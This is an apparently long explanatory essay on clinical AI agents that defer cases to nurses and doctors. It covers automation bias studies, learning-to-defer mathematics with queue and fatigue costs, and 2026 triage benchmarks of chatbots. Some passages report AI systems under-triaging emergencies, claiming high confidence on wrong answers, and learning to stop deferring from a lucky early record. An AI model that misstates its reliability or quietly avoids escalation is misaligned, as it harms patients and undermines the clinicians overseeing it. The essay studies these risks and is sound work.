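Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of them, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

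Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A logged edit therefore doesn't mean that someone checked the content. The Taiwanese nurses who changed more than half of their AI-written handover drafts may have been correcting facts or only changing the wording.

The blood clot and ketoacidosis cases are missed deferrals, in which the software wrote a routine reply to a message that needed urgent attention. The doctor's approval was the last chance to stop that reply, and in this experiment it caught only a minority of such cases. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the same signs when writing their own replies.

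Doctors appear more careful in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in pilot programs used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. But doctors in a pilot can skip drafts they dislike, and Biro's study showed that doctors can edit a draft without catching its error.

Thorough checking can work, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, reviewing 200 items would take 15 hours. A refill is shorter than a visit note, but a nurse who approves 200 refills in an hour, at 18 seconds each, is almost certainly not checking them as thoroughly. For patient messages,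 Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing a reply may take longer than writing it.

### What the deferral message does to the person who reads it

An agent that defers avoids giving a wrong answer, but the wording of its message can still affect the person's judgment. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on 198 members of the public, who looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs. An AI system had deferred all 80 photographs. For each one, participants saw no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

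People who saw only the note were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for people who saw neither the note nor the prediction. Bondi and colleagues think people took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%.

The prediction was right for half of the photographs, so it could have helped as often as it hurt. But people and the AI tended to find the same photographs difficult. People had little to gain when the AI was right, because most already agreed with it, and were easily swayed when it was wrong, because they were often unsure. On the photographs the AI got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw the prediction alone, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. An agent defers many of its cases because they are hard, so a tentative answer attached to a deferral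 may mislead most when the nurse is also unsure.

The participants were not experts and the effects were small. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for every task, and a later experiment with clinicians gave a less reassuring result.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) again studied patients with respiratory failure, and recruited 259 clinicians in nine states. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the diagnoses the software would have hidden.

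| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with a deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. For example, clinicians who read that the model had deferred on heart failure were less likely to treat it than clinicians who had no AI. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

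Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the patient did not have the disease, despite ticking the box. Or the diagnoses that still had a score on the screen may have come to mind more easily. The second explanation would matter more for an agent that settles some parts of a case and defers others than for one that hands over the whole case, as in the wildlife experiment.

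Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This might be because people learn with practice what a deferral means. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups properly. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

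Models of deferral that assume the human is always right, or is unaffected by the message, leave all this out. The practical risk in an agent's messages is a partly completed list. Suppose the message about the woman on lisinopril said "dose matches record, pharmacy confirmed, kidney function: deferred". A nurse could easily read that as two checks passed and nothing wrong with the third. It would be safer to write "Not assessed: whether she needs a kidney test before her next dose. Please decide."

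The message still needs the evidence and the urgency, but it could leave out the agent's guess when the agent defers because it doesn't know the answer. Nobody has tested this wording on nurses, so a clinic would be extrapolating from experiments with wildlife photographs and with treatment decisions in an online survey.

### When most deferred cases are alike

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three standard learning-to-defer systems on chest X-rays, only about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems could defer a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital would probably want this, but it means that collapsed lungs are much more common in the images the radiologist sees than among the hospital's patients.

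Pesenti and colleagues tested whether an uneven mix of classes affects people's judgment of deferred cases. They asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Some participants saw an even split, while others saw a set in which 90% of the galaxies belonged to one class. People did worse on whichever class was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the split was even, but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

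Research on visual search would predict the opposite, since airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, much as students do when the answer on a multiple-choice test is "B" five times in a row. In the skewed groups, people who switched after a long run were more likely to switch wrongly.

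In the 200-request clinic, the mix is fairly even when 32% of the deferrals are needed, but close to the skewed condition when only 8% are. For the skewed mix, the galaxy result suggests that the nurse would start acting on requests that need no action, while the visual search research suggests that the nurse would miss the rare patient who needs help, which is the worse error. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which takes almost no effort, but they did not test whether it helps.

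### From prepared cases to a working clinic

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than a clinic would tolerate. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms, half of the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice, and 22% of the drafted messages. Reviewers of an agent that is wrong once in a hundred renewals will have much less reason to stay alert, and Biro and colleagues thought that even their mostly correct drafts had made doctors less vigilant. For this reason, the experiments probably understate the share of errors that a reviewer would miss.

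Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. Participants had no real patient to protect, and those who felt uneasy could not phone the patient or ask a colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and all three differ between an online survey and a clinic. The experiments also had no queue, phone calls or second patient getting worse nearby. Under-reliance is also a concern, since clinicians in live care sometimes ignore red alerts that are correct.

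The percentages don't transfer, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its nurses will miss two-thirds of an agent's errors. But the direction of the effect was the same for radiologists, hospital doctors and family doctors, and for real and simulated AI, so it would be unwise to assume that nurses are an exception.

### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

Explanations are the most popular remedy but have done little so far. In the 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. Accuracy with biased advice was only 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study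 of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when the AI also showed heatmaps. The additional gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant.

Some explanations may make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In the 2026 study of 46 physicians, with a supporting citation, the share who adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the share who resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The cited answers may also have been more plausible, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the answer was right.

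This points to a risk in the earlier suggestion that an agent quote the patient and link to the recording, because the link could reassure a nurse who never opens it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI was easy compared with doing the task alone. A six-word quotation in the message meets that condition much better than a link to a ten-minute call.

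There is less evidence on confidence displays. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), but the mammography experiment did not test this. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and wrong scores still reduced accuracy by 12 points. The study had no comparison group that saw only a yes or no, so the scores may have prevented some of the harm, but not most of it.

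Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that it reduces over-reliance. People have to commit to an answer, because the clinicians in the 2025 study read the case first and wrong predictions still misled them. But the human then does the whole task, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. If committing to an answer takes one minute, it adds 28 minutes to a day with 28 deferrals, but three hours and 20 minutes to a day with 200 approvals. A clinic could require this step only for high-risk drugs, and ask the nurse "Any reason not to renew?" before showing the agent's draft.

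Kadem and Al-Khazraji (2025), in *Human-Clinical AI Agent Collaboration*, propose that an agent should disengage when it detects that the clinician is not paying enough attention. They report no trial of this design. In a short-staffed clinic, the agent could withdraw help when staff are busiest, so someone else would need to take over the work.

A clinic could test its own reviewers, rather than rely on figures from doctors in Baltimore, by adding a few fake prescription renewals with known errors to the approval queue. It would block these renewals from reaching a pharmacy and count how many the nurses stop. Researchers use planted errors to measure people in much the same way, but none of these experiments tested whether planting errors in routine work keeps reviewers alert.

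Five planted cases a week, at one minute each, would take only five minutes, but reaching 20 cases would take four weeks. If nurses caught seven of those 20, the catch rate would be 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 59%. That would be enough to show that nurses miss some errors when approving cases, but the estimate would be far too imprecise to judge any one nurse. The clinic should pool the results and tell staff that it is doing so, particularly if they already feel watched.

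## The mathematics of when to defer to a busy expert

A clinic still has to decide which cases its nurses should see, however many errors they catch. The usual mathematical rule is that an agent should defer when the expected loss from its own error is higher than the loss from asking a human.

Suppose a wrong renewal carries a loss of 100 points and a nurse's review a loss of 2. The points can stand for money, harm or a mixture, provided both losses use the same scale. If the agent's answer is right with probability h, its expected loss from error is 100 × (1 − h). That exceeds 2 whenever h is below 98%, so the agent should defer below that threshold. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. If an error carries a loss of 1 and asking always carries a loss of c, a system should answer only when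 its confidence is at least 1 − c.

With these weights, one error is as bad as 50 reviews, which would justify the more cautious setting in the 200-request clinic if the extra reviews had no other effects.

The rule so far treats the nurse as always right. If the nurse gets 5% of these cases wrong, at the same penalty of 100 points per error, the expected penalty for asking is 2 + 5 = 7 points, so the agent should defer only when its confidence is below 93%.

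### Learning who is better at which cases

A nurse's error rate also differs from one kind of case to another. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which accounts for this. In the paper's example, a model is bad at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues prove that the fixed-cost rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same for every patient case.

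Mozannar and Sontag write the goal as a single quantity to minimize:

> L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ′(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the information the system has about the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the machine's answer and m is the expert's. The function r(x) is 0 when the machine answers and 1 when the expert does. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each case incurs either the machine's loss ℓ or the expert's loss ℓ′, which can include a penalty for using the expert's time. E is the average over all cases.

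If all errors are equally bad and asking the expert has no downside, the machine should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. For example, it should keep a case it is 70% sure about if the expert would be right 65% of the time, but defer a case it is 90% sure about if the expert would be right 95% of the time.

Training the machine first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag show with an invented population of two groups. The machine is too simple to fit both groups, and the expert is already perfect on the larger one. The machine should therefore fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but when trained alone it is fitted to everyone and does badly on both. Their method avoids this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer, so the machine learns what to answer and when to defer in the same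 training run.

Training a model to defer requires a record of what the expert would have said, and collecting it uses up the time that deferral is supposed to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual expert queries. CoDoC, a 2023 system for medical images, saves effort by leaving the original model unchanged. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as using a second AI model, which looks at the first one's confidence score and either accepts its reading or hands the image to a clinician.

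### A test with real radiologists' readings

Most tests of learning to defer simulate the expert. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without an AI tool's suggestions. For each of 14 possible findings on an image, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, a trained router decided who should answer.

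| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI suggestions | 92.3% |
| Router choosing between AI and unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Router that can also show radiologists the AI's suggestions | 97.5% |

The best router deferred 38.2% of cases. Standard learning to defer, which cannot show the radiologist a suggestion, did no better than the AI alone. The gain therefore seems to come from choosing when to show AI advice, which makes sense if advice helps people on some cases and misleads them on others.

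There are several reasons not to expect 97.5% in a hospital. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one artificial expert. A hospital can't consult such an expert, and pooling hides the difference between good and poor readers. The figure is also the best result from 40 combinations of router and input data, which ranged from 92.0% to 97.5%, and 324 images is a small set for comparing so many combinations. The same pattern appeared in two larger collections of X-rays, but for those Sun and colleagues had to simulate the effect of the AI's suggestions.

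The saving in work is even less certain, because a "case" here is one question about one image. A router that used only the type of finding, and nothing from the image, did as well as any other, but it makes the same choice for every patient. If it defers questions about fractures, a radiologist has to open every X-ray to look for fractures, and may save very little time by skipping some of the other questions.

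### Adding the queue

Learning-to-defer methods usually apply a fixed penalty to each case they send to an expert. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that this suits crowdsourcing, where a company can buy another answer at any time, but not a hospital department. The department has a fixed team, so every case sent to it makes later cases wait longer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the wait for the expert in the decision to defer. In the model, at most one request arrives in each period. The agent decides whether to defer using the number of deferred cases already waiting, b, and its confidence in its own answer. In the experiments, a language model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence level is the share of answers that agree. Each confidence level has a true accuracy, h.

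There are three costs:

- an error cost for each wrong answer the agent gives
- a review cost for each case it defers
- a waiting cost for each case in the queue, charged every period

The expert is always right but works at an unpredictable pace. The queue has a maximum length, and when it is full, the agent has to answer everything itself.

The best policy compares the expected error cost with the marginal cost of deferral, M(b), which is the review cost plus all the extra future cost that one more case in the queue will cause. The agent should defer when

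> h < 1 − M(b) / error cost

Saketos and colleagues prove that M(b) never falls as the queue gets longer. The agent therefore needs less confidence to keep a case when more cases are waiting.

They also tested methods that learn when to defer but ignore the queue, and measured their regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knew every accuracy from the start. When the expert finished a case in only one period out of five, these methods kept the queue full about half the time, and their regret was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware method. When the expert finished every case before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account made no difference.

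Scarce time also changes which cases the agent should send. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study a human who can take only a fixed share of cases, say 10%. The best policy subtracts a "shadow price" for the human's time from their expected accuracy, then gives the case to whoever scores higher. Suppose a nurse has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the agent is 60% accurate and the nurse 62%. On the second, the agent is 90% accurate and the nurse 99%. An agent that goes by its own confidence would send the first case, but sending the second would raise expected accuracy by 9 percentage points instead of 2.

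### The last decision of a shift

The last decision of a shift is simple enough to work out by hand because no later requests can join the queue. Suppose the penalties are 100 for an error, 2 for a review, and 1 for each period that a case waits. In each period, the nurse has a 0.5 chance of finishing one case.

If b cases are already waiting, the nurse has to finish b + 1 cases before the new one is done. Each takes 1/0.5 = 2 periods on average, so the new case takes (b + 1)/0.5 periods. The waiting charge starts only in the next period, so we subtract 1:

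> M(b) = 2 + ((b + 1)/0.5 − 1) = 2b + 3

| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Agent defers answers below | An answer that is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97% | Deferred |
| 3 | 9 | 91% | Deferred |
| 4 | 11 | 89% | Kept |
| 9 | 21 | 79% | Kept |

An answer that is 90% reliable has an expected loss of 10 from error. When no cases are waiting, deferring to the nurse has a loss of 3, so the agent defers. When nine cases are waiting, deferring has a loss of 21, so the agent uses its own answer. With these values, the agent never defers an answer that is more than 97% reliable.

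This calculation assumes that the nurse keeps clearing the queue at the same pace after the last request, but many clinics close. If a period is five minutes and the clinic shuts for 14 hours, a case left overnight waits at least 168 periods and incurs a penalty of at least 168 points. An error incurs only 100, so under the rule the agent would keep the case even if its answer were certain to be wrong. A clinic that gets this result should arrange night cover or reconsider its penalties rather than follow the rule.

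### Lower standards on busy days

One objection to a threshold that moves with the queue is that it treats patients at the same risk differently. A renewal with a one in ten chance of being wrong goes to a nurse at nine in the morning but not at four in the afternoon, when the queue is longer. Patients may also be sickest on busy days, as they were when sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic.

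The loss of accuracy can be large. When Saketos and colleagues multiplied the penalty for waiting by 100 in one simulation, the share of cases the agent deferred fell from 49.6% to 22.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.1%. The agent was working as intended, because accepting more errors is close to optimal when waiting is penalized that heavily.

The best defense of lowering the threshold when the nurse is busy is that delay also harms patients. With nine cases waiting, a new one takes about 20 periods to resolve, or an hour and 40 minutes if a period is five minutes. Keeping the threshold at 97% would lengthen the queue by sending the nurse more cases, and a patient with an urgent problem could end up waiting behind a dozen who didn't need the nurse.

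Whether this defense works depends on what the waiting cost represents. If each point represents harm to waiting patients, the policy trades one clinical risk against another, and a lower threshold may be right. If it represents overtime or complaints, the clinic is accepting more medical errors to save money. Wang and Rachev count every cost, including lost customers, as expected monetary loss. That may suit a bank, but a clinic should at least keep the two kinds of cost separate.

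The model also leaves out most of what a clinician would want to know. The policy depends on the agent's confidence but not on the request itself, and all errors count equally. As written, it would treat a report of chest pain the same way as a question about tablet size if the agent were equally confident about both. Clinics can address this in several ways.

A red-flag rule exempts the most dangerous cases from the calculation. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a remote-monitoring agent with a fixed tie-breaker: "If immediate safety risk is uncertain but possible, choose EMERGENCY." One patient had a blood pressure of 172/117, a slow pulse, and no contact for six days. Most human reviewers chose to keep monitoring, but the agent chose emergency, and two independent adjudicators agreed. A single case can't show how many cases the tie-breaker needlessly classifies as emergencies.

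*Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) uses a similar idea in a simulated review process. It caps escalation according to each service's capacity and separately sets a safety floor. A clinic that uses both has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. For red-flag symptoms, the safety floor should take priority, and these cases need their own route to a human so that a full queue doesn't block them.

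Red-flag cases still use staff time. If three of them join the nine cases already waiting, the threshold for an ordinary request drops from 79% to 73%. The rule protects the patients it covers partly by taking staff time from other patients, so a long list of red flags can undermine the safety it is meant to provide.

For cases that are serious but not emergencies, the clinic can raise the penalty for an error. If a mistake with a blood thinner carries a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold with nine cases waiting is 97.9%, which is stricter than the threshold for an ordinary renewal when nobody is waiting. But the agent has to recognize that the case is serious, and it may be judging this from the same phone call it has misunderstood.

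More staff would raise the threshold for everyone. If the nurse could reliably finish one case every period, the marginal cost with nine waiting would fall from 21 to 11, and the threshold would rise from 79% to 89%. Sometimes there is no substitute for more staff. Wang and Rachev identify a capacity limit beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. The 200-request clinic would reach such a limit if its nurse had only two hours a day for deferrals. At five minutes each, the nurse could close 24 of the 28 that arrive each day, so the backlog would grow by four daily until the agent deferred less, the nurse worked faster or somebody else helped.

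The limit can also be reached without more requests. An agent may become less reliable, for example after a change in how the clinic records prescriptions. Wang and Rachev show that a less reliable agent should defer more at any given queue length, which puts more work on the same team. In their model, a drop in reliability is known immediately, whereas a clinic might take weeks to notice it.

The last option is to give the agent a narrower task. A clinic could stop it from handling kidney-related drugs if it is often wrong about them and no nurse has time to check. This prevents the agent's errors, but requests that can't go to a pharmacist or wait safely come back to the same nurses by phone. Narrowing the task does at least make the staff shortage visible, whereas a falling threshold hides it.

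### Learning only from deferred cases

The worked example assumed that the agent knows how reliable its answers are. In practice it has to learn this. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, it learns only from the cases it defers, because the expert's answer eventually shows whether the agent was right, and nobody checks the cases it keeps.

An agent that learns how reliable it is only from the requests it defers can become overconfident. Suppose it answers one kind of request correctly 80% of the time, and it defers the first five to an expert. There is a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that all five of its own answers were right. If the agent treats that record as its true reliability, it concludes that it is always right, stops deferring these requests and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Getting the first few answers wrong does less damage, because the agent keeps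 deferring and the expert's later answers correct the estimate.

In simulations by Saketos and colleagues, a method that relied on simple averages had regret ranging from 11 to 10,658 across runs on the same set of mathematics problems. Runs with fewer deferrals tended to have higher regret.

The remedy is to act on a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy still reasonably consistent with the evidence. With a planned total of 100,000 requests, the formula puts this estimate at only about 6% after five correct answers out of five. It would take about 460 correct answers in a row to pass 97%. A clinic with 200 requests a day takes 500 days to reach 100,000, and a rare kind of request might not come up 460 times in that period. A less cautious version of the formula did better in all nine tests, so a clinic would probably want something like it.

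Trusting the agent's stated confidence, instead of learning when to defer, worked badly on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two main language models were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

A clinic can also audit some of the cases the agent keeps, an option the model leaves out. If an auditor checks a random sample every week, the agent's record no longer depends entirely on its own decisions to defer. The checks need to be independent, because a nurse who sees the agent's draft first may agree with a mistake, which the agent would then record as a success.

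### Fatigue

The expert in these models is as accurate on the hundredth case as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, bases each new decision partly on how many cases it has already deferred in the session, while keeping the human's total share of the work within set limits.

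FALCON's simulated humans improve as they warm up, then tire. In one example setting with a session of 100 cases, a reader starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after five deferred cases, then falls to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60. A hard case that FALCON would defer early in the session may therefore stay with the AI if it comes late.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. They scored each method by its average accuracy across different divisions of work between human and AI. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On a set of everyday photographs, it beat the best alternative by 0.8 points when the simulated humans barely tired and by 5.0 points when they tired quickly, after each method had trained on that pattern of fatigue.

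These results show that FALCON can adapt to fatigue that follows a curve like the one its designers chose. They don't show whether nurses tire this way. In the simulation, every deferred case is equally tiring, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes, and there is no recovery until the next session, even after a lunch break. A tired simulated reader picks a wrong answer at random, whereas a tired nurse is probably more likely to miss a problem than to report one that isn't there. The count of deferred cases also starts at zero, though a nurse may have been on the ward for six hours before the first deferral of the day. Pesenti and colleagues found that people's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases they receive, which FALCON's curve doesn't include.

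The only evidence from real readers is a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues applied that decline in their simulation of colon slides, without testing any tired people, and FALCON again did best.

A clinic could look for such a decline among its own staff by comparing the share of planted errors nurses catch early and late in a shift. It would need roughly 430 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 66%, which would take more than a year and a half at five a week.

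## Tests of whether language models escalate the right cases

A rule for deferring cases is useful only if the agent can recognize an urgent case and roughly estimate how often it is wrong. In 2026, several groups tested language models on this, mostly with written cases whose urgency the researchers had decided beforehand. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than it needs. In a clinic's agent, under-triage leads to missed deferrals or deferrals that wait in the wrong queue, while over-triage leads to unnecessary deferrals.

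### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York soon tested it on 60 invented cases. They wrote each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and gender. For each version, they had the chatbot choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

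ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies it was tested on, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). When the wording played down the symptoms, its advice shifted strongly toward less urgent care. DHInsights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also sent roughly 65% of nonurgent cases to a doctor. In one case, it described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

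The effect of played-down symptoms should worry anyone designing a phone agent, because patients often play their symptoms down. The woman who wanted more lisinopril, for example, called herself a "bit wobbly" after nearly falling and blamed a stomach bug.

The 52% figure, however, comes from only four of the 60 cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that only these four had "go now" as their single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements such as blood tests. The 52% represents 33 failures in 64 responses to these cases, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. Ramaswamy said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the system did well with strokes and severe allergic reactions,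 but the figure apparently excludes those.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 cases to six other models and varied the wording and the form of the answer. The table covers the same four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
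| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |

The scorers had classified all the misses in the last row as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. The doctor who audited a sample of the answers thought this advice was reasonable. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in prose.

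The retest makes the 52% a less reliable estimate of how often models miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because it didn't test ChatGPT Health. A clinic's software also has to turn an agent's recommendation into one of a few queues, so the clinic should test the agent with the queues it will use. The clinic also needs a rule for conditional advice. For example, if the agent asks a patient to check their ketones and the patient hangs up, the case should go to a nurse instead of staying open.

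### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

A larger test found fewer missed emergencies and many more false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They had often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly, but did not call it an emergency because there was no suicidal intent or violence.

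The chatbots made 786 errors, of which 763 were over-triage. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, and classified only 19.6% of these correctly. Some of those cases are probably ambiguous, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, a trade-off that any deferral threshold involves. But they mostly ranked cases sensibly and put the cut-offs between triage levels in the wrong places. Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs using one set of messages, then tested them on reworded messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved without reducing the share of emergencies recognized. A clinic could adjust its agent the same way, but it would need to check the result on new patients.

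The information available to the model also matters. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) ran the Mount Sinai benchmark on a tool made for physicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the tool under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies overall, with a rate of 25% when the case gave only symptoms and zero when it included measurements. An agent that has access to recent test results or home readings may be safer than one that has only the patient's account.

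The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were available by March 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Later models may do better, but clinics shouldn't assume so. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families and found that changes in the share of emergencies recognized ranged from a fall of 3.6 percentage points to a rise of 7.1. A clinic should rerun its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

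### A model alone and a person using it

In all of these tests, the model received a complete description of the case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when a person has to supply that description. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK scenarios to imagine, such as a sudden severe headache during a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

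Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

Information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, many people didn't include it in their answer.

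An agent that sends the case to a nurse itself doesn't rely on the patient to act on its advice, but it still depends on what the patient tells it. Fixed questions on topics such as fainting and new drugs should help, though this study didn't test them. The study also used old models, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Small differences in wording could substantially change the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this study and the ChatGPT Health test, Ranji advised patients not to use public models for diagnosis or triage for now.

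### How an agent can estimate its own reliability

An agent is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% certain are right. To defer the right cases, it also has to be less confident on the ones it gets wrong. Otherwise, no confidence threshold can separate them from the rest.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were "high", although the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 53% of the time. Confidence was high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that sent every case with a lower rating to a human would have referred about 73 cases and caught none of the 23.

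Saketos and colleagues used another method, counting how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. This exposes errors when the answers vary, but not errors the model repeats, and it worked poorly on their medical exam questions. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent chatbots the same messages three times, the answers barely changed, so this method would probably have exposed few of the chatbots' errors.

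A clinic can also have a second model check the first, which works best when the two make different mistakes. But in the retest of the Mount Sinai cases, the six models chose the emergency department in only four of their 12 answers to the original version of the asthma case without measurements. If that was the right choice, a second model would often have confirmed the first one's mistake. A checker may do better with a narrow question, such as whether the caller mentioned nearly falling. It should also work from the transcript without seeing the agent's conclusion.

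These few measurements give little support for letting an agent handle a possible emergency without escalating it just because its confidence is high. Red-flag rules are safer here, provided the software detects the red flag.

### Guardrailed AMIE

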